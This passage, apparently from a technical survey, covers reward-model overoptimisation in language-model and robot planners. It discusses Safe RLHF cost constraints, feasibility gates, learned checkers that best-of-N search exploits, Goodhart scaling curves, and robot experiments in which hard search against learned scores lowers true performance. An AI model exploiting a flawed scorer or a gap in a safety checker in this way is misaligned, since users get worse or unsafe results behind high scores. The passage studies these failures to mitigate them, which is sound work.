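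where η is a step size. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023 for training chatbots, works this way. One model scores how helpful a response is, and another, the cost model, scores how harmful it is. Training maximises average helpfulness while holding average cost below the limit.

A constraint on average cost allows individual trips to exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is €1,000 and the planner can write three trips. One costs €600 and scores 6, one costs €1,000 and scores 7, and one costs €1,400 and scores 10. If the average cost must not exceed €1,000, the policy with the highest average score is to write the cheapest trip half the time and the most expensive half the time. The average cost is then exactly €1,000, but half the travellers overspend by €400. The average score is 8, compared with 7 for always writing the €1,000 trip.

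Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, so the average meets a limit of zero although the second response is unsafe. They also report that their starting model already met the average limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and that further training under the average constraint did not make it safer. They propose counting negative costs as zero, so that savings on one trip cannot offset overspending on another.

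The violations gᵢ in F already have that form. If the limit on the average violation is zero, practically every plan must comply to meet it. However, the weight can then never come down, because the average violation is never below zero. If the limit instead allows 5 per cent of trips to go over budget, the weight can settle, but one traveller in twenty may get a trip they cannot afford.

Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model will satisfy its constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost when the model generates a response.

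Lagrangian training can also fail to converge. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a game in which one player changes x to raise the product xy and the other changes y to lower it. Each simultaneous step of size α multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, x and y spiral outwards, and the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. Averaging over the steps can still give the right answer, but a developer deploys the model from the last step. Li and colleagues add a predictive correction to both updates and prove that the final policy converges. For neural networks, they prove only that it gets near the optimum. Their proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin. If the violation measure never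 goes below zero, no policy has that margin unless the developer allows some violations.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) recommends replacing the adjustable weight with a fixed weight λ. The penalty is λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit, and zero when the cost is within the limit. According to the paper's theorem, if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max, a λ of at least R_max/ε keeps the excess below ε.

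The proof assumes that a compliant policy has a reward of at least zero, which fails for signed scores. With R_max = 10 and ε = 1, the theorem gives a penalty weight of 10. If the only compliant plan scores −10 and another plan scores 10 with an excess cost of 1.5, the second plan wins because its penalised score is −5. Doubling the weight to 2R_max/ε fixes the proof, because two scores can differ by at most 2R_max. Even then, the theorem limits only the average cost during training, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Their version of best-of-N penalises each candidate separately, so the corrected bound applies to the selected response, provided at least one candidate complies.

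Their experiment on the weight does not settle the dispute either. With λ fixed at 30, their cost model rated every response as safe, including those to prompts written to circumvent the safety training. When λ moved between 3 and 10, many responses to those prompts remained unsafe. But the fixed weight was at least three times as large, so its size may explain the difference. The fixed weight also made the responses much less helpful.

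Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue instead that developers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One reason they give is that some solutions cannot be selected by any penalty weight. For example, if the three trips lose c points for every €100 spent, they score 6 − 6c, 7 − 10c and 10 − 14c. The €1,000 trip beats the cheap one only if c is below 0.25 and the expensive one only if c is above 0.75, so no value of c selects it. A penalty on overspending alone avoids this problem, because any weight above 0.75 per €100 over budget selects the €1,000 trip. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism, and Pandit and colleagues use one, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

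Ramirez and colleagues raise another objection that applies to any fixed weight. Anyone can check a limit of €1,000, but lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning even though it relaxes the rule just as surely as raising the limit would. They prefer adjustable weights for training, though in one of their examples the Lagrangian method converged only after they damped its updates.

When an ordinary program can check the rule, a developer choosing among finished plans can avoid the dispute with a feasibility gate, which rejects any plan that breaks the rule. The gate acts like an infinite penalty weight, needs no limit on the score, and applies to each traveller's plan instead of an average. However, if one draft in ten is feasible, a pool of 16 has no feasible draft about 19 per cent of the time. A developer can sensibly use penalties to guide revision or training and apply the gate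 to the final choice.

### When the checker is a learned model

A program can add up prices, but checking whether a trip suits a wheelchair user may require judging descriptions of hotels and streets. If a trained model makes that judgement, the constraint check has errors that a search can exploit.

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a learned filter followed by best-of-N. The filter wrongly accepts a few unsafe responses, and the scorer picks one of them if it scores highest. Suppose one draft in 100 is an unsuitable trip that the filter accepts and that outscores every suitable trip. The planner returns such a trip whenever its pool contains one, which happens with probability 0.63 for 100 drafts and 0.99 for 500.

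High average accuracy in the filter gives little protection. If one draft in 1,000 is of this kind and the filter is right about all the others, it is 99.9 per cent accurate, yet 3,000 drafts give a 95 per cent chance of a bad choice. The risk depends on whether wrongly accepted trips dominate the very highest scores. If their scores follow the same distribution as those of suitable trips, more drafts do not make a bad choice more likely. However, they might plausibly score higher, because a glowing description can cause the filter to accept an unsuitable trip and the scorer to overrate it.

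In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to sensitive words, and rated as unsafe a reply that merely told someone to call a locksmith. A planner trained against such a model could learn to avoid the words without removing the harm. They also trace some errors to learning from comparisons. Among k responses there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs but only k labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so training the model to rank one safe response below another can cause it to classify the lower-ranked one as unsafe. Their replacement, trained directly on the labels, accepted 786 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF model, but human experts judged 72 of those (9 per cent) unsafe.

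Weaker selection limits the chance of returning an unsuitable plan. Wachi and colleagues prove a bound that uses the same χ² measure of selection as Bakshi and Bose's. If 1 per cent of accepted plans are unsuitable and χ² is at most 3, the chance of returning an unsuitable one is at most 18 per cent, however many drafts the planner writes. But weaker selection cannot remove the unsuitable plans that the filter let through. The analysis of best-of-N also requires independent drafts, which a planner that revises its work does not produce.

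### How a gate changes the scorer's accuracy

Even a perfect gate can make a scorer less useful, because the scorer may owe its apparent accuracy to recognising infeasible plans. Let z be 1 for a feasible plan and 0 for an infeasible one, with equal chances, and suppose that

V = 4z + q and R = 4z + e

where q and e are independent and each has a variance of 1. Here V treats an infeasible plan as worth less to the traveller. The term 4z has a variance of 4, so V and R each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. Their correlation across all plans is 4/5, or 0.8.

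Among feasible plans z is always 1, so V = 4 + q and R = 4 + e, which are uncorrelated. The score only indicated whether a plan obeyed the rules, and the checker already supplies that information. Once the checker rejects infeasible plans, picking the highest score amounts to drawing a feasible plan at random, with an expected value of 4 whether the planner writes 10 drafts or 10,000. Bakshi and Bose's result implies that no way of selecting on this score can guarantee a gain.

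The usual test of a scorer, which measures its accuracy on random pairs drawn from all plans, would miss the problem. This scorer agrees with the true ranking on about 75 per cent of those pairs but on only 50 per cent of pairs of feasible plans, which is no better than chance. A developer who uses a gate therefore needs to measure accuracy on plans that have passed it.

The overall correlation can also understate how useful a scorer is once the gate removes infeasible plans. For example, a scorer that gives expensive hotels high scores, and so favours trips that break the budget, might have R = −4z + q. Its correlation with V is −0.6 across all plans, but it ranks the feasible plans perfectly.

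A gate also weakens the search. If one draft in ten is feasible, a pool of 256 leaves about 26 plans for the scorer to rank. With normal errors, the largest error among 26 plans averages about 2.0σ, compared with 2.8σ among 256. Bakshi and Bose's worst-case allowance falls further, from 16σₑ to 5σₑ, where σₑ is now the spread of errors among the feasible plans. Best-of-256 allows a KL divergence of 4.55 nats. Finding a feasible plan uses log 10, or 2.3 nats, which is about half of that, and only the rest goes towards a higher score. A gated planner may therefore show less overoptimisation than we would expect from its number of drafts.

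This protection is lost if the language model uses the list of broken rules to fix the failed drafts, because nearly all 256 can then be ranked by score again. Developers comparing planners at equal search strength should count the plans that pass the gate as well as the drafts.

### Requirements nobody encoded

Penalties and gates do not protect a preference that is missing from both the scorer and the checker. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values, such as comfort or variety, and a resource constraint that prevents all of them from rising at once. A machine optimises a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it to free resources and raise an attribute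 that the proxy rewards, so it would not yet have settled.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the proxy rewards only revenue and engagement, both starting at 3, while diversity and well-being start at about 6.4 and cannot fall below zero. Total utility starts at 18.8. The proxy rises throughout as the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, but utility rises only until it reaches 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

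For a travel planner, the resource is the hours in a day. If neither the scorer nor the checker accounts for rest, the planner can fill every free hour with another sight until the traveller has no time to rest. Hard constraints can worsen the conflict, because under a fixed budget, money for another attraction has to come from something else, such as a quieter hotel.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when the loss can become arbitrarily large. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and moving far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Rest cannot fall below zero hours, so the loss from omitting it on one trip is limited, though omitting other attributes could do more harm. A learned scorer takes the whole itinerary as input, so its score may also depend slightly on attributes nobody listed. Best-of-N chooses only among drafts the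 language model has written, most of which probably include some rest. Repeated revision and reinforcement learning come closer to the full optimisation in the theorem.

One proposed remedy is to hold the attributes that the proxy omits at their starting levels. If the proxy values the remaining attributes correctly, any gain in it is then a real gain. A planner could approximate this by starting from an ordinary itinerary and changing only what the traveller asked about. However, a developer cannot easily protect attributes that nobody has listed.

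The alternative is to keep revising the proxy. At each stage, the person directs the machine towards the attributes that matter most to them at that moment, relative to the resources each one uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps then improve the outcome, provided the machine does not waste resources and the person can update the proxy before the machine has changed too much. A traveller who sees the Lisbon plan after two rounds can ask for a free afternoon. If the planner runs twenty rounds before asking, that afternoon may be full, and the rest of the trip may depend on the sights that fill it.

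## Experiments on text generation with a stand-in for the true preference

Developers cannot work out from theory how badly real scorers err on the texts that a search selects. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, because the differences are small and each level of search strength needs many judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the human judges.

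A language model writes answers to many prompts, and a large model, called the gold scorer, rates them. For each pair of answers, a program records the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Smaller scorers learn from these records as they would from human choices. The experimenters then optimise a language model against one of the smaller scorers, while the gold scorer rates the results without influencing the optimisation. A falling gold score indicates overoptimisation.

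The gold scorer is usually much larger than the scorers that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which uses the same design to test ensembles, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture. A small scorer should therefore be unable to copy the gold scorer perfectly.

The design measures only how far a small model departs from a large one, so it misses any gap between the large model and people. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. They also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. If both scorers overrate glowing prose, the gold score rises with the learned score and the experiment records an improvement.

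The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" from their experiments illustrates the problem. The best of 10 answers by learned score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

These experiments use answers and dialogue, without hard constraints such as budgets or opening hours. They therefore provide evidence about exploiting the scorer, but not about breaking constraints to get a higher score or exploiting gaps in the constraint checker.

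### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family. The gold scorer had 6 billion parameters, and the learned scorers had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold scorer labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the experimenters kept a tenth of them for testing. In most experiments, the model being optimised had 1.2 billion parameters.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and G the gain in average gold score. Two formulas fitted the results:

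Best-of-N: G = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the scorer. Roughly, α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the search reaches answers unlike those in the scorer's training data.

With best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

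For best-of-N this decline is slow, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. If the gold score peaks at N = 100, the formula predicts that 74 per cent of the gain remains at N = 10,000 and that none remains at about five million. A developer who overshoots the peak would waste a lot of computation long before the selected answers became worse than ordinary ones. Laidlaw and colleagues would call this reward hacking only at that later point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed its predictions up to N = 60,000.

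Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against learned score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL limit that suits best-of-N is therefore little help in deciding how far to train a planner.

Larger scorers and more data both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over the same data left the gold score unchanged, while one pass over four times as much data raised it substantially.

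The size of the optimised model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gaps between their learned and gold scores were almost the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so the result is only weak evidence that today's much stronger planners would exploit a scorer no more than weaker ones do.

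Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned score but did not measurably improve the gold score. It made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping early would. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also calls the KL term inadequate on its own, but cites the same experiments as evidence.

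Replacing the scorer during training might help more. If developers train a new scorer on fresh comparisons at the start of each of k equal stages, the reinforcement-learning formula becomes

G = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using two stages instead of one would raise the gain by 69 per cent at the distance where the gain from a single scorer would peak. This figure comes from a formula that Gao and colleagues derived but did not test. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances covered in each stage can be added together.

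### A law for the amount of preference data

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one from a simple model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* and test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer.

Their model assumes that the gold scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the probability that any given answer is a candidate for a new request. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

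σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from the kind of argument that bounds the largest error in best-of-N. The other limit follows from counting the answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are candidates for the new request. The data contain no information about any other answer, so no method can do better than finding the best of those 2pM, and the earlier bound on the largest of several normal draws applies.

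Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and scorer achieves a gain of this order. They take about √(2M) answers and use the M comparisons to compare every pair. For example, roughly 5,000 comparisons completely rank 100 answers. The gain has the same order if the labels contain random Bradley–Terry errors. Up to constant factors, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K).

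A developer should therefore let K grow like log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. Since best-of-N has a KL divergence of about log N − 1, the useful number of drafts grows in proportion to the number of comparisons. For example, if p were 0.001, 300,000 comparisons would support a K of 5.7 nats, or about 800 drafts. Nobody has measured p for travel plans. It would be small if comparisons between Lisbon trips revealed little about trips to Kyoto.

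Aouad and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot requests, about a third of them about coding. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote 600 answers to each, giving 300 comparison pairs per prompt. They trained scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each scorer reached at any N.

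They fitted formulas of the form a + b·f(M) to the peaks. The table gives R², the share of the variation each formula accounts for, in four of their ten settings. "Reweighting" means choosing among the 8,192 answers with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the learned score. It is an idealised version of KL-penalised training.

| Scorer | Labels | Search | f = √(log M) | f = log M | f = √M | f = M |
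|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker, because the two curves have nearly the same shape over this range. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger scorers with exact labels but found no difference for the smallest. The noisy labels, a third of which differed from the exact ones, worsened the fit but did not change the general pattern.

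Either way, returns diminish steeply. According to the √(log M) formula, a developer who has gone from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would need about 1.2 billion to get the same improvement again. The experiment increased prompts and comparisons together, from 2 prompts to 1,000, so it cannot show whether a developer should collect more comparisons per city or cover more cities.

The older law, from Gao and colleagues, describes how the gold score rises and falls as search gets stronger, while the new law, from Aouad and colleagues, describes how the height of the peak depends on the data. The new formula levels off once K exceeds log M and never turns down, because the theory assumes a scorer that makes the best possible use of its comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold scorer to choose the N at which each peak occurs. A developer without a gold scorer would have to guess where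 to stop and would usually get a lower gold score than the law predicts.

Some other differences limit the comparison. The new fit starts at 600 comparisons, well below the threshold of 2,000 that Gao and colleagues reported, perhaps because the newer scorers started from much better language models. The 2022 experiments included reinforcement learning, while Aouad and colleagues only reweighted existing answers. They list policy training and human preferences among the tests still to do. The assumption that gold scores are normally distributed seems less important, because the law fitted the overall results even though scores were skewed for the four prompts they examined.

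### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues explain why a single peak is so common and use the explanation to choose N. They replace each learned score with its percentile u among the model's ordinary drafts, so that u = 0.99 marks a draft that outscores 99 per cent of them. Let v(u) be the average true value of drafts at percentile u. The draft that best-of-N selects has the probability density N·u^(N−1), and its expected true value is

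E_N[V] = ∫ v(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

Treating N as a continuous number and differentiating gives

dE_N[V]/dN = ∫ v(u) · (1 + N log u) · u^(N−1) du

The factor 1 + N log u is negative below the percentile exp(−1/N) and positive above it, so a small increase in N moves probability from drafts below that percentile to drafts above it. This percentile is the 90th for N = 10 and the 99th for N = 100. If true value rises with the learned score through most of the range but falls among the very highest scores, increasing the number of drafts raises the average true value at first and later lowers it.

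In a toy example, they set v(u) proportional to u¹²(1 − u), with a maximum of 1 at about the 92nd percentile. The average value is 0.19 for a single draft, 0.68 for the best of 12 or 13, 0.27 for the best of 100, and 0.03 for the best of 1,000.

Their theorem that true value changes direction at most once applies to best-of-N and other methods that steadily shift probability towards higher scores. One of these is best-of-Poisson, which draws the number of candidates at random and closely approximates the best possible trade-off between learned score and KL divergence.

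The theorem as stated allows any bounded true value, which is too broad. Suppose a draft is worth 1 if it lies between the 30th and 70th percentiles or between the 99th and 99.9th, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 0.41 for one draft, 0.42 for the best of 2, 0.11 for the best of 10, 0.54 for the best of 100 and almost zero for the best of 10,000. It changes direction three times as the number of drafts grows. The conclusion holds if v(u) changes direction at most once, which is plausible for many scorers, but a developer has to check it.

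True value changes direction at most once. It can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the last pattern "reward grokking".

HedgeTune, their method for choosing the search strength, needs a sample of drafts with both a learned score and a true score. It converts the learned scores to percentiles, uses the sample to estimate the derivative above, and finds the N at which that derivative is zero. It can also tune soft best-of-N, which weights a fixed pool of drafts by exp(λR), by finding the λ at which the covariance between true value and learned percentile is zero. A zero derivative can mark a trough as well as a peak, so a developer should also compare the true value on either side.

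True scores are expensive to obtain, so Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune then finds where those scores peak, so any errors in them can affect the result.

The sample must also cover the top of the score range. Best-of-100 has a 63 per cent chance of selecting a draft from the top 1 per cent, but a random sample of 1,000 judged drafts contains only about ten such drafts. A developer would do better to have extra high-scoring drafts judged and to weight the sample to account for them.

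Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and deliberately reversed the learned score's ranking at the top of the range. They measured success as the chance of choosing a summary clearly better than a random one. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, tuned soft best-of-N beat ordinary best-of-N on this measure by about 10 per cent from around N = 50 onwards.

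They also trained small scorers on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a reward model built from human preferences. They tested these scorers on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Overoptimisation was stronger when a quarter of the labels were wrong and when the scorer had less data. Where the true score rose and then fell, tuned soft best-of-N reached about the same peak as best-of-N with a well-chosen N, then stayed nearly level as the pool grew. With some scorers, any selection made the answers worse, so a random draft was best.

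When a planner's drafts must pass a feasibility checker, N counts only the drafts that pass, and the judged sample should contain only those. If the peak is at N = 13 and one draft in ten passes, the planner should write about 130 drafts.

### Limits on the scores themselves

Developers often combine several scores, one for each aspect of quality, and each may stop being useful at a different value. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) use the term "proxy point" for the value beyond which increasing a score further makes the results worse.

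Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. They used two scores: METEOR, which measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and a score from a classifier that checked whether the line had the same intent as the real reply, such as informing or asking a question. As a stand-in for true value, they averaged six other automatic measures of wording and variety. They chose these measures because optimising either score eventually made the average fall, and did not intend the average as a model of human preference.

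Training on either score alone first raised the evaluation result and then lowered it. A surface fitted to the evaluation results as a function of both scores had its highest point at a different pair of values from the two separate peaks, because the scores are correlated and training on one also changes the other. Targets from the joint surface worked better than targets from the separate peaks.

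Their most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding the average of each score at its proxy point. The weight on each score adjusts during training, as in the Lagrangian method for constraints. It rises when the score is below its proxy point and can become negative when the score is above it, so that training pushes the score back down.

This method and a variant that only required each score to reach its target both outperformed training with fixed weights. Moskovitz and colleagues gave the fixed-weight method ten tuning runs, the same number they had used to find the proxy points. A third version maximised the combined score while keeping each score at or below its limit. It did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

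The targets had to be fairly accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10 per cent too low, the evaluation score improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. Targets 10 per cent too high led to overoptimisation. A search that adjusted the targets during a single training run saved much of the computation but still needed repeated access to the evaluation measure. The range of workable targets was also small, so the search may have started near a good answer.

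Neither score came from preference comparisons, and the experiment covered one small model and one task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single learned reward model and finds its proxy point with a gold scorer, a setup closer to the planner's.

A limit on a learned score looks like a hard constraint mathematically, but its justification is different. The traveller sets the budget, whereas a proxy point comes from an experiment with a particular scorer and model, and a developer must measure it again when either changes. An itinerary that scores above the limit may be excellent. If the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, rejecting every plan above the limit would discard the plans that are best on average.

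Like the cost limit in Safe RLHF, the constraints of Moskovitz and colleagues apply only to averages, so low-scoring itineraries can offset others whose high scores come from flaws in the scorer. A score limit also doesn't enforce any rule about the trip, and an itinerary with a score of 7 can still be €400 over budget. A developer who wants to prevent both exploitation of the scorer and broken trip rules needs a checker for the plan and a separate target for the score, measured on plans that pass the checker.

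## Experiments on robot planners that search against learned preferences

Unlike the text experiments, which optimise single answers, Bakshi and Bose's robot experiments test their theory on a controller that plans sequences of steps by searching against a score learned from preference comparisons. The controller contains no language model and its tasks have no hard constraints. The experiments can therefore show whether a planner exploits errors in the learned score, but not whether it breaks constraints to raise its score or exploits gaps in a constraint checker.

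### How the controller searches

The controller uses Model Predictive Path Integral control. It starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every time step, this policy proposes actions for the next 20 steps. The controller makes 256 copies of the proposal, adds random noise to each and simulates where each copy would take the robot. A scorer rates every simulated step, and the sum of these ratings is the copy's learned score R. The controller then averages the 256 action sequences, weighting each in proportion to exp(R/λ). It executes only the first action of the average, then starts again from the robot's new position.

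The temperature λ sets the search strength. Gentle search uses a λ of 3, so a lead of one point multiplies a copy's weight by 1.4. Hard search uses a λ of 0.01, so a lead of 0.05 points multiplies the weight by about 150, and nearly all the weight goes to the top few copies. Hard search is therefore close to best-of-256 at every step. A 150-step episode with the robot arm involves 38,400 candidate plans.

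Bakshi and Bose compared the learned scorer with a perfect scorer, which uses the task's real reward, and with the cloned policy without search. They also tested uniform averaging, which gives all 256 copies the same weight and so adds noise without selecting anything. In the main experiments, the controller plans with the same simulator in which the robot moves, so it predicts the result of every action correctly. If the controller does worse with the learned scorer than with the perfect scorer at the same temperature, the difference is due to errors in the learned score.

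Two of the tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, require a simulated walker to run forward. Their scorers learned from 2,000 comparisons that crowd workers made for *Uni-RLHF* (2024), a platform for human feedback. The workers' choices agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 per cent for Hopper. In the other main tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer, slides a plate to a target or opens a window. For these, a program compared pairs of short clips by true return, with occasional random errors that left 86 to 88 per cent of its labels correct.

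Bakshi and Bose also labelled drawer and plate clips themselves. They watched two clips side by side in random order and could answer "can't tell". One of them labelled 300 drawer pairs, called 18 per cent ties and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6 per cent of the rest.

### What harder search did

The table shows the average true return, which is the task's real reward summed over an episode. The scales differ between tasks.

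| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Uniform averaging | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search | Perfect scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd | 412 | 233 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd | 502 | 418 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic | 898 | 852 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human | 898 | 852 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate-slide, 500 synthetic | 1,111 | 1,051 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

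The drawer gives the clearest result. The cloned policy opened it in all 10 runs. With 500 synthetic labels, gentle search opened it in 18 of 20 runs and hard search in 11. With the human labels, gentle search opened it in all 20 runs and hard search in none. With the perfect scorer, however, hard search beat the cloned policy. The hard-search failures meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition of reward hacking, because the robot did worse than it had before any search.

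The evidence from the walkers is weaker. On HalfCheetah, gentle search may have helped, but this is uncertain because the cloned policy's average return of 412 has a standard error of 114. Going from gentle to hard search then lowered the return with the learned scorer and raised it with the perfect one. On Hopper, even the perfect scorer's return fell, from 575 in gentle search to 396 in hard search, because the robot toppled before the end of most episodes. The controller plans only 20 steps ahead, so it can miss a fall that comes later. Much of Hopper's loss is therefore unrelated to the learned score.

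On the window task, hard search raised true return from 295 to between 375 and 392, regardless of the number of labels. Random noise did little damage to the cloned plan on this task, and selecting with the scorer gained more return than the noise lost.

Increasing the number of synthetic labels from 500 to 2,000 helped hard search on the drawer task, where it scored 948, above the cloned policy. On plate-slide, it scored 319, even lower than with 500 labels.

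Bakshi and Bose also plotted true return against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the controller's weights and equal weights. Within each task, the points lay near a curve of the form ad − bd², the same shape that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N on text. The walkers' returns peaked at a d of 1.0 to 1.2, which is about as selective as drawing at random from the top 60 to 95 of the 256 candidates and much less selective than taking the best one. On the drawer task (with 500 labels) and plate-slide, true return fell from the start, so no amount of search was safe. On the drawer task, the initial slope rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels and became positive at about 1,200 labels.

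The losses also occurred when the controller lacked the exact simulator or the scorer lacked precise positions. When the controller planned with a learned model of the robot's movements, hard search reduced the drawer return from 842 to 650. A scorer that saw only camera images had almost the same held-out accuracy as the original (0.87 against 0.88), but hard search against it opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

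In a separate test of best-of-N, the robot chose among N noisy versions of its next action. With a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, the highest-scoring of 16 actions did worse than a single noisy action on the drawer (530 against 755) and plate-slide (375 against 878) tasks. With 2,000 comparisons, choosing by score beat a single noisy action at every N.

Other robot studies have made best-of-N work with far more data. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, trained a scorer with 7 billion parameters on 20 million synthetic comparisons. The scorer raised a robot's average success on unfamiliar real-world tasks from 35 to 60 per cent. In simulation, it improved on the unaided robot after training on more than a million comparisons. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, later found that the same scorer failed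 to pick the best actions when instructions used difficult wording. They attribute this to a shift away from its training data.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The drawer scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels ordered 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its score had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the controller's own candidates. If scores and returns are roughly normal, it would order about 52 per cent of candidate pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The Hopper scorer, by contrast, correlated more strongly with the true reward on the candidates (0.66) than on individual steps of the labelled data (0.08).

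The labelled drawer clips came from attempts with added noise ranging from none to a great deal, so a scorer could order most pairs by telling competent attempts from botched ones. The candidates at a given moment all start from the same position and are variations on one competent plan, so the scorer has to detect much smaller differences to choose well among them.

Unlike held-out accuracy, the correlation on the candidates was informative. In 11 of 13 settings, it predicted within 6 per cent how fast the true value of the selected plans would change as search began. But a developer who measures it only along the cloned policy's usual path will be too optimistic, because the scorer ranked candidates less accurately in the situations that hard search reached. This happened in every setting where search exploited the scorer, except HalfCheetah.

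The human labels made the problem worse. The scorer trained on 300 of them had the highest held-out accuracy, 0.97, but produced the worst drawer results. Bakshi and Bose traced this to the 55 pairs the labeller had called ties. Training treats a tie as a 50 per cent preference, which pushes the two scores together, but the controller needed scores that showed which of two similar movements was slightly better. When all 300 pairs were ordered by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the 245 decided pairs, also in their true order, it never opened the drawer. The smaller number of labels was not the cause, because dropping 55 pairs at random still gave 6 of 10.

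This explanation is incomplete. The drawer stayed shut in 4 of 10 runs even when every pair was labelled correctly. On plate-slide, the labeller marked a similar share of pairs (17 per cent) as ties, yet hard search scored 1,066 with the human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same 300 pairs.

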